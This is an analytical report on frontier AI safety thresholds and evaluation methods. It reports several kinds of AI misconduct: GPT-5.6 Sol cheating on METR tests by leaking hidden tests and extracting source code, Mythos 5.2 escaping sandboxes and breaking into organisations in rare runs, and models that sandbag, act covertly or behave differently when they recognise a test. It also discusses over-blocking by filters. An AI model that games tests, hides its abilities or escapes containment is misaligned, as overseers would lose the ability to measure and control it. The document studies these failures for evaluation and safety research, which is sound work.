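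The unreleased models also help to show a lasting increase in the speed of progress. As thezvi notes, one could argue from the public models alone that Claude Mythos was a single jump, with progress at its usual pace before and after. That would make the later line look steeper only for a while. The newer models kept to the steeper line, and Anthropic accepted in the Mythos 5.2 card that a change of slope now fits the scores better than the one-time jump it had previously reported.

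METR gave its overall judgement separately from the slope. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the interval around the slope because the interval covers only the scatter in the scores, not the possibility that the scores are a poor measure of progress.

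| Whose estimate | What it describes | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card | Speed-up of progress | At least 1.5 times | – |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | Speed-up of progress | 1.7 times | – |
| METR, November study | Slope of the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR, November study | Overall judgement, on well-specified tasks | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
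| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 card | Its own fit to the index | 1.88 times | 1.62 to 2.28 |

The scores could mislead because the index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at those than at work that calls for judgement. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities, so a doubling on checkable tasks alone might not meet it. The ratio also depends on the baseline, and METR warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company had once sustained a pace 20% faster than METR's baseline, the ratio that counts for the threshold would be 1.9 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.6. But if Claude was already speeding up the research by 2025, the pace without AI was slower than the baseline and the true ratio is higher.

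According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR read the result it wanted into ambiguous data.

### How much of it AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it called this figure very uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

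This part of the threshold is met if it is plausible that AI is substantially responsible. That doesn't require 80%, so this part would still be met if METR's estimate were a good deal too high.

Cotra worked out what doubled progress would imply about Anthropic's researchers. The company in the example normally gains 3 times from computing power and 3 times from better methods each year, or 9 times in total. Doubled progress means two years' gains in one, or 81 times. If computing power still contributes only 3 times, better methods have to contribute 27 times (3 × 3 × 3), which is three years of progress on methods in one. Cotra's own range for the speedup in methods is 2 to 3 times.

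Finding better methods takes both researchers and computers to run their experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that AI speeds up only the researchers. In the simple economic model she uses, the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of the researchers' speed, so making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast takes researchers who work 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises this to about 10 because each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

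Anthropic employees gave a similar figure in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on her assumptions. If she had given researchers a weight of 0.7 and experiments 0.3, instead of weighting them equally, a threefold speed-up in methods would need researchers to work only about 5 times as fast.

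Her calculation shows why people can misunderstand each other when they discuss this threshold. At the same company, an engineer may get through ten days' work in one while a director sees the models improving at twice the old pace.

Outsiders cannot check most of the case that AI caused the acceleration. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page study, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The reasoning behind the 80% figure is largely gone, as is the analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that might slow progress again. METR said it saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but also that its understanding had changed several times during the work and that it was not confident. Bottlenecks matter because the threshold requires that the trend seem likely to lead to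 even greater acceleration.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and could show other companies how to go faster, but he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a company report in the coming weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

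The argument about the roadmap is serious, because spreading the methods would add to the danger the threshold is meant to detect. But it means that companies will often have the strongest reason to withhold the evidence the public most needs. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the data.

### "Observe" and "expect"

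Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its study. In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, which describes the company and its risks to investors, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's study that Anthropic apparently already had. Three days later, in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that it had not.

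For the card, Anthropic fitted its own line to the index and found progress at 1.88 times the earlier rate, thezvi reports. It also repeated the fit 100 times, presumably on varied versions of the data, and 32 of the fits put the rate at 2 or more times the earlier one. If the index is a fair measure, there was roughly a one-in-three chance that the pace had already doubled.

Both Anthropic's interval and METR's include 2, so neither shows whether progress has doubled. That would take an interval entirely above or entirely below 2. Given the estimate of 1.88, a company that asks whether a doubling is more likely than not would decide that the threshold hasn't been crossed, while one that treats a threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule that out, as Anthropic did with biology in 2025, would treat this one as crossed. More data would narrow the interval, but each new data point is another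 model, so the answer may be out of date by the time there are enough.

thezvi objected strongly to the verdict, arguing that nobody could read METR's study and then say with confidence that the pace had not doubled. He also noticed that METR had tested an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had weakened the model on purpose to stay under the line. The difference between the versions is real, but he offers no other evidence for the motive.

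Anthropic's verdict also doesn't match the wording of the policy. Anthropic said it believed that using the model internally did not speed up its research progress by a factor of 2, which concerns AI's effect alone. Under the policy, the threshold is met if progress as a whole has doubled and AI is plausibly responsible for much of that. Suppose progress is running at 2.1 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 1.1. AI alone has then raised the rate to about 1.9 times the old one, so Anthropic's statement in the card would be true even though the threshold had been met.

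A model can also reach the threshold by fully replacing the research staff. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could automate all of Anthropic's AI research, but was uncertain. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model solved a clear majority of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work.

When Anthropic told investors on 10 November, the day after the card, that it had met the threshold, it was relying on "expect" rather than "observe", as the passage thezvi quotes from the amended prospectus shows. The policy allows this because it says "observe or expect", so either is enough. The best estimate was 1.88 and successive estimates had been rising since September, so the threshold was probably not met under "observe" but was fairly clearly met under "expect".

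But the wording only partly excuses the card. The same policy applied on both days, and under it, assessing the current model can't settle whether the company has met the threshold. It is hard to see what Anthropic could have learned overnight that changed its expectations. The word "expect" is also too loose, because the policy doesn't limit how far ahead the doubling may be. A company that expected AI to cause a doubling ten years from now would meet the condition as written.

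Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans for this level include ambitious security projects, keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for signs of trouble, and systematic tests of how its models behave. It commits to delaying a model mainly when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have anything similar, or when all its competitors can show they have contained the risk and Anthropic cannot yet match them.

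Anthropic's duty to share risk reports with an outside reviewer could also depend on whether it has seen a model cross the threshold or only expects one to. The reviewer must see the full text if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one it concludes has crossed this threshold. Since its November decision rested on future models, Anthropic could argue that Mythos 5.2 is not highly capable and that the requirement starts with a later model.

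## Whether tests show the most a model can do

METR and Anthropic both estimated research speed from test scores, and most verdicts in biology, cyber and control also rest on test results. A developer that concludes from a low score that its model is below a threshold assumes the testers saw roughly the best the model can do. In controllability tests, where the good result is finding no bad behavior, it assumes they saw roughly the model's worst behavior. Either assumption can be wrong, for much the same reasons in every field.

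### Tools, attempts and budget

A model works through a long task by writing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The text it reads and writes uses up a budget, which testers count in tokens (short pieces of text, often only part of a word). When the budget runs out, the attempt ends and usually counts as a failure. Two testers with different budgets can therefore get different scores from the same model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is really a claim about the test set-up unless it includes how the testers drew those abilities out.

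AISI has measured how a model's token budget affects its test results. According to The Decoder, models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. On software tasks, success rates rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The newest models improved further with more than 100 million.

A tight token budget distorts results most on long tasks. AISI explains that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones. The Last Ones, its simulated company network, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no successes and might have concluded that no model could take over the network.

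*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a better way to run this test. Models had five runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and the software condensed earlier parts of a run so the model could continue. Scorers gave credit for each of nine milestones in the attack, which shows how far a model got before it failed.

An attacker could afford a budget of this size. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, so 30 million tokens would cost between $240 and $1,200. A developer that stops testing at a few million tokens may be trying less hard than a moderately determined criminal would.

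ITPro reports that AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks to keep the results comparable. The limit is sensible for ranking models, but the results don't show the most each model can do. AISI found faster progress when models could use more tokens, so the limit can also make progress look slower than it is.

Test results also depend on which tools a model has. A model that fails when asked a question once may succeed if it can run code and check its work, so a test without those tools can miss what the model is able to do. The research group Apollo Research calls this blind spot the "evals gap", according to *Frontier Lag*.

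The usual remedy is to put more effort into testing. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports joint work with Irregular, concludes that testers need large token budgets to understand recent models. One of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated goes further and calls for testers to use the resources that attackers in each scenario would have, including extra training and several copies of the model working together. Those resources would be very different for a student and a state, and Stelling and colleagues scored the framework 75% on this point partly because it does not specify them.

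Testers can also plot the score against the budget. If the score has levelled off, a larger budget probably won't change the verdict, though a new tool still might. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Holding back on purpose

A model could get questions wrong on purpose if it had learned that a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. Researchers call this sandbagging, and they test for it by giving a model a reason to do badly. For example, a model taking a quiz might come across a document in which its developers say they will remove its knowledge of the subject if it scores too high. A lower score than usual would suggest that the model is sandbagging, but a normal score would not rule out that it sandbags for other reasons.

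To detect sandbagging, developers read the model's written reasoning, examine its internal activity, and check whether a little extra training raises its score by more than the model could have learned from that training. METR maintains a dataset called MALT, with examples of sandbagging and of reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly. Some examples arose naturally, and researchers prompted the model to produce others.

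These methods can miss things. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it could do so without being detected. Claude Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at acting covertly, and Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, quotes the system card as saying that this is especially true when overseers can't see the model's reasoning. Anthropic still thinks it would notice harmful acts in high-stakes situations, because the model did poorly in absolute terms on new tests of covert action. But a model that was very good at acting covertly could also hide that ability, so a low score on these tests is less reassuring than on almost any other.

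None of this shows that models are holding back on today's biology or cyber tests. It shows that developers can't simply assume they aren't.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour without any plan to deceive its developer, much as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera.

Models' ability to recognise tests has been a known problem for over a year. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 did so at a significant rate and did not always mention it. By November, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were voicing suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic expected the problem to grow as models became more capable.

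cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a second measure from the Mythos 5.2 card, based on the model's internal activity rather than on what it wrote. An investigator with tools for reading that activity went through the transcripts of Anthropic's behavioural tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

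Suppose Mythos 5.2 behaved well in 1,000 such tests, and its conduct in 43% of them is no guide to how it would act in real use. The other 570 tests would still be informative, but the 430 uninformative ones may not be a random selection. A model is probably more likely to suspect a test when the situation looks contrived, and the tests that tempt it most strongly to misbehave are often the most contrived, so the uninformative tests could be the ones that matter most.

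cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers don't know how far to adjust their confidence in the results. They can't even be sure of the direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's sense that it was in a test. Safety-related behaviour changed, but by different amounts and in different directions in different models. Models that mention a test often behave more safely, which would make real use look safer than it is. But a model that takes a real situation for an exercise may also be more reckless, as some agents may have been at AISI in July.

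A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) distinguish what a model represents internally, what it writes, and how it responds when researchers alter its internal activity. They found that awareness can show up in one of these and not in another. In the Olmo family of models, awareness was present before the developers taught the models to follow instructions. It grew during the next stage of training and then stayed level.

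Removing a model's awareness of being tested may not be easy during training either. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a recorded talk, describes a short training run in which this awareness rose even though the speaker's team had first filtered out every example where the model showed it.

Some researchers are trying to make tests look more like ordinary use. Ivanov reports that he made tests that were indistinguishable from real user data. Others try to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. In one experiment in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, researchers trained a model to add a particular kind of label to its computer code in tests but not in real use. This habit showed them when the model thought it was being tested, even if it didn't say so. When they pushed its internal activity towards "real use", the habit weakened. This is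 encouraging, but the researchers had trained the habit into the model themselves, and awareness that develops naturally may be harder to change.

The problem would also matter much less if models behaved the same way whether or not they suspected a test. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. But testers can only find out whether a model does this by comparing how it behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't, the comparison cheema wants published.

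A model that misbehaves less in tests can be more worrying than one that misbehaves openly. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved fairly openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something more serious. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It also said that normal pre-release testing can't determine whether a model has fewer bad tendencies or is hiding them, since that would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

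### Three answers for one model

METR measures a time horizon for software tasks much as AISI does for cyber ones, but it looks for the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time rather than 80% of it. It has about 230 tasks, and the model typically tries each one eight times. METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures, which can be written as

p = h^β / (h^β + t^β)

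where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With β = 1 and a horizon of 10 hours, the model would complete a one-hour task about 91% of the time and a 40-hour task 20% of the time.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that are too long for the model and some that are short enough. In January 2026, METR increased its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the top of the new range. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above that length are unreliable. Longer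 tasks are expensive to add because the surest way to learn how long one takes is to pay an expert to do it.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the measurement even harder, because METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. Sol sometimes put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests used to mark its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

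| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares testing the model to weighing someone who is 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 pounds in boots.

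A model that cheated in all eight attempts at a 20-hour task would score 0 out of 8 if cheating counted as failure and 8 out of 8 if it counted as success. If METR excluded those attempts, it would have no data for that task. There are so few long tasks that a handful like this can determine where the curve crosses 50%. When the model appears to pass nearly all the long tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the longest one, and the estimate is mostly a guess about a part of the curve where METR has no data. Excluding the cheating attempts did remove all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why that interval runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

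Counting cheating as failure is probably too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut, but counting it as success is too generous, because the model didn't do the work. The true horizon probably lies between the two figures, a range far too wide to be useful. METR considers none of the figures robust, because each depends heavily on which cheating it detected and how it treated those attempts. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

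METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That inference is reasonable, but it is weakest when a model suddenly breaks away from the trend, which is the case a threshold is supposed to catch.

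The cheating also showed skill, because a model that extracts hidden source code might well pass a test of hacking, even though it fails a test of honest software work.

### What 50 clean runs leave open

Suppose a tester runs a model 50 times, each run is independent, and the model never does the dangerous thing. The true rate could be zero. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians often look for the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

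(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The test therefore can't rule out a rate of about 6%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs.

At a rate of 5.8%, a million uses would produce about 58,000 dangerous events. The true rate will often be much lower, but even at 1 in 10,000, a million uses would produce about 100 events, and a 50-run test would find none 99.5% of the time. To lower the upper limit on the rate to one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million runs without a dangerous event.

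Anthropic's figures show how easily a small test can miss dangerous behaviour. Mythos 5.2 escaped a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios. A random sample of 50 of those scenarios would have had about a one in five chance of including no escapes (0.969⁵⁰ ≈ 0.21). The break-ins at real organisations were far rarer, with three in 141,006 runs. At that rate, a 50-run test would have had about a one in a thousand chance of catching one.

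The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and they often aren't. If a tester runs five scenarios ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the fifty runs count as only five observations. Even if all five are clean, the true rate could be as high as 45%.

It also assumes that the test resembles real use. Ordinary work may give a model fewer incentives to misbehave, but a million users will create situations that no tester thought of.

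Rare successes matter in tests of ability too. A model that can write a working exploit in 1% of attempts has about a 90% chance of failing 10 times in a row, so a small test will probably miss the ability. An attacker who can make 500 independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Developers have responded with much larger automated tests. If OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 coding tasks had found no cases of a particular behaviour, the upper limit on its rate would be about 1 in 18,000. Monitoring after release covers far more uses than any test, but it detects a rare event only after it has happened.

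### When the tested model is not the one in use

A developer may train a model further between testing and release, and may give it new tools after release. A model that was harmless when it could only answer questions may need another assessment once it can run laboratory equipment. Outsiders can also make an assessment out of date, for instance by writing better software for running the model.

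Outside testers usually see an early version of a model, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra and METR did with Mythos 5.2. The version METR saw was better at AI research than the released one, and some of that difference may have been deliberate. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic limited the model's gains in certain research skills during training, such as improving the design of language models. This gives some support to Zvi Mowshowitz's suspicion about the release, but it doesn't show that Anthropic aimed to stay under a threshold, since a company could have a good safety reason to limit those skills.

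In a case like this, the early test overstates how dangerous the released model is, whereas a test understates the danger if the model improves afterward.

One remedy is to give a verdict that also covers small future changes to a model. After testing GPT-5 in August 2025, METR said that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose a risk through automated research or through models copying themselves. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed in November, METR checked whether OpenAI had made any important changes to the model's design, its training incentives or what it could access. It found none and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, so it judged the new model a low-risk improvement.

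This saves work, but small changes add up. Anthropic's alignment argument for Mythos 5.2 similarly sets out what has changed since the previous argument. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi likes this format but thinks it could keep an old argument in use after it has stopped holding. The approach also assumes that abilities grow smoothly, and Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that they might change suddenly with scale.

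### Which errors hide a crossing and which exaggerate one

Weak elicitation and sandbagging can both hide that a model has crossed a threshold, because they make it look less capable than it is. Small tests can hide this too, if testers conclude that a model lacks an ability because they saw no successes, or that it behaves well because they saw no incidents. For example, the laboratory trial with novices didn't detect a large benefit, but the interval around its estimate was too wide to rule one out.

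Test results overstate a model's ability when the test is contaminated, as may have happened with Astra on ExploitBench, when cheating is counted as success, or when the version tested is an early one that is stronger than the released one. A test can also be easier than the real task, as when a simulated network has no defenders.

Models that recognise a test often behave better, so evaluation awareness mostly hides problems with control. It can also exaggerate them if a model takes risks only because it thinks the situation is fictional. Saturation doesn't bias the result in either direction, so developers can interpret the same near-perfect score as confirming what they already expected, whether they were worried or not.

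Errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel out. A cyber test can have both too small a budget, which hides a model's ability, and too few defenders, which exaggerates it. Finding out which matters more requires changing each and rerunning the test. When a model is said to have crossed a threshold, the main risk is that the test exaggerated its ability. This can be fairly easy to check, for example by trying new flaws or switching the defences back on. It is harder to check whether a test hid ability, which is the main risk when a model is said not to have crossed, because a tester can never rule out that a better set-up would have got more out of the model.

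## Who decides that a threshold is crossed, and on what burden of proof

Since no test removes all doubt, somebody has to decide how much doubt to accept. Two people who agree on the wording of a threshold and on every test result can still reach opposite conclusions if one requires proof that the model is dangerous and the other requires proof that it isn't.

### One body of evidence, two verdicts

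Suppose the tests leave a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company with a rule-in standard might require 95% confidence that the model has crossed it, so it would report "not crossed". A company with a rule-out standard might require 95% confidence that the model has not crossed it. It has only 70% confidence, so it would treat the threshold as crossed. These two companies would disagree about every model with between a 5% and 95% chance of having crossed the threshold.

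One way to choose a standard is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Say that unneeded safeguards cost C, that a missed crossing costs 20 times as much, and that p is the probability that the model has crossed. Going without safeguards then has an expected cost of 20C × p, and adding them has an expected cost of C × (1 − p), since they are wasted only if the model is below the line. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

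20p > 1 − p, so p > 1/21 ≈ 4.8%

The company should therefore treat the model as having crossed the threshold once the probability that it has reaches about 5%, even though it probably hasn't. Including the cost of the safeguards in cases where the model does need them changes this figure only slightly, to exactly 5%.

The cut-off depends on how much more harmful a missed crossing is than unneeded protections. If the two are equally harmful, it is 50%. If a missed crossing is 1,000 times as harmful, it is about 0.1%, and hardly any test could make a company sure enough to clear its model. A company could reasonably use a very low cut-off in biology, where an epidemic can't be undone, and a higher one for persuasion, where harm comes slowly and people have time to respond. The same calculation applies to research speed. If Anthropic's fits in November meant a 32% chance that its pace had doubled,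 extra protections were justified as long as a missed crossing is more than about twice as harmful as unneeded protections (0.68 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 2.1).

The calculation also assumes that safeguards work. If they prevent only half the harm, the cut-off rises to 1/11, or about 9%, because adding them achieves less. The higher cut-off is a poor reason to release the model without safeguards. A company whose safeguards are this weak should also consider holding the model back, which costs more but prevents more harm.

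### What precaution costs

If a company puts a precautionary label on 20 models, each with a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold, an average of 19 labels will be false alarms, although every decision was sensible. People who see repeated warnings without a disaster will pay less attention to the next one, which may be correct. OpenAI's High label in biology already covers its cheapest current models. Publishing the estimated probability next to the label would help readers tell a 5% warning from a 60% one.

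Restrictions also burden researchers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one biology request in 10,000 is malicious and that a filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 100 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Vetting customers reduces this problem, but a famous university will probably get approval more easily than a new company or a small laboratory in a poor country. In cyber, withholding a model also keeps it from people who repair software, such as the Mozilla team that used Claude to strengthen Firefox.

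C should include these losses. If blocked research delays a vaccine, a missed crossing may be only 5 times as harmful as unneeded safeguards, rather than 20 times, which would raise the cut-off to 1/6, or about 17%. Precaution can also fail to improve safety if it drives customers to a rival with an equally capable model and weaker filters.

### Thresholds derived from expected harm

The ratio of 20 is only an assumption. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to estimate the harm itself, so that every company could work from the same minimum. For each kind of attack they use

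expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

and they add up the extra harm that a model makes possible. Their starting point is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, then assume how many more attempts AI would add and how often those would succeed. The table gives their figures for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview that anyone can use.

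| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Share that succeed | Damage per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for logins | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
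| Takeover of a large firm's network | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft from a large firm | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four kinds of elite attack | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |

The total added harm under open public access is $67.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues set the limit at $1 billion, the threshold for catastrophic damage in California's SB 53. To stay under it, safeguards would have to cut dangerous use to about 1.5% of what open public access allows. They estimate that filters on a public service would leave $39.3 billion of added harm, while restricting the model to vetted customers would leave $0.32 billion. Publishing the model for anyone to download would double the harm to $135.8 billion. Whether a model exceeds the limit therefore depends partly on how its developer releases it.

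Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that little of this has been measured. They chose the ten rows so that the baseline added up to $500 billion, and they have no source for the effect of each kind of release. The 60% is Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated company network, which had no defenders. When they instead multiply estimated chances for each step of such an attack, they get 8.4%. Using 8.4% in the two large-firm rows would reduce them from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, and the total to about $52 billion.

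Public access would still exceed the limit 50 times over, so that conclusion is robust within the model. But the limit is a poor fit, because SB 53 refers to $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while most of the total here comes from many small thefts over a year.

A more serious problem is that 73% of the harm comes from the first four rows, which require little skill. A model that never completed The Last Ones would still be assigned $49.9 billion in harm. Much weaker models would also exceed the limit, so the calculation can't show where a threshold for advanced hacking belongs. It also leaves out the help AI gives defenders, who are probably best equipped against these simple attacks. If defenders cancelled out all the harm in those four rows, $18.25 billion would remain.

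Perhaps for this reason, the minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed The Last Ones at all, using up to 100 million tokens. The lower end of the confidence interval would have to be above zero, so that one lucky run couldn't trigger the safeguards. But with the type of interval they specify, a single success in any number of runs puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would still be enough.

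Even so, an outsider could check such a rule, and it would have treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High after it completed the network in 2 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold for it to cross. (Anthropic's cyber tiers are in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework.) Anthropic still chose to keep the model from the general public, and states in the system card that the policy did not require this.

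A shared minimum also tends towards the least demanding rule that any company has accepted. For AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of progress at five times the earlier rate for at least three months, and they calculate a rate of 2.66 times for Mythos Preview. In November, Anthropic told investors it had met its own threshold when its best estimate was 1.88 times, a rate at which the proposed minimum would have required nothing of the company.

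### What is missing for biology

The same formula applies in principle to biology, with deaths and injuries in place of dollars. In cyber, breach reports and simulated networks give at least rough figures for all three inputs. In biology, the number of sophisticated attacks each year is close to zero, nobody has measured the chance of completing one, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can supply estimates, but there is no record of past attacks to check them against.

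Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Help with the hardest stage therefore raises the overall chance most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five stages each have a 90% chance of success and one has a 1% chance. The chance of completing all six is about 0.6%. A model that makes an easy stage certain to succeed raises this to only about 0.66%, while a model that raises the hard stage to 10% raises it to about 6%. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models already do well. The result depends on how much AI helps with the practical stages, and no estimates of that exist.

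Biology also lacks an equivalent of The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that models have not saturated, that several groups have validated, and that covers the whole process. They found none, so they only sketch a future threshold. Experts would estimate the uplift at each practical stage, a computer would simulate many combinations of their estimates, and the threshold would be crossed if overall success at least roughly doubled at the 90th percentile of the results. Read literally, a 10% chance of a doubling is enough. This rule would suit someone who thinks a missed crossing is nine times as bad as unneeded safeguards, so choosing the percentile involves a judgement about the burden of proof.

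### The Berkeley proposal

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, had proposed another method in January, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked uncertain facts where the probability of each fact depends on the facts leading into it. In a network for phishing, the number of victims might depend on how convincing a model's messages are, how well attackers can tailor and automate them, and how many the email filters catch. The diagram includes defences from the start, whereas the expected-harm calculation sets AI's help to defenders at zero.

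A network also shows how far a new test result should change a verdict. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model would push successful phishing above an agreed limit. It runs a test that gives a worrying result 80% of the time if the model would do this and 20% of the time if it would not. After a worrying result, the probability is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

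and after a reassuring one it falls to about 2.7%. With a cut-off of 5%, the test decides whether the company adds safeguards. If the test were weaker, with worrying results 60% and 40% of the time, a reassuring result would leave the probability at about 7%, and the company would have to add safeguards whatever the test found.

The Berkeley group uses phishing as a case study but doesn't propose a definitive threshold. In a later workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues describe practical problems with the group's method. A standard network can't contain loops, so it struggles to represent attackers and defenders adapting to each other. It also grows quickly. If ten yes-or-no facts affect an outcome, someone has to estimate its probability for 1,024 combinations. Jackson and colleagues, who include people behind both methods, don't choose between them and report no consensus on what counts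 as the state of the art.

A regulator can more easily compare a dollar figure with a legal limit, but a network better shows how one uncertainty affects another. This matters because most risk models assume that their inputs are independent. Both methods still rely largely on experts' guesses, so neither could settle a disputed verdict today. But they can already show which guess the verdict depends on, which a phrase like "meaningful uplift" cannot.

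### How few company thresholds have numbers

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published grades for twelve companies' safety frameworks, based on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting what others already do.

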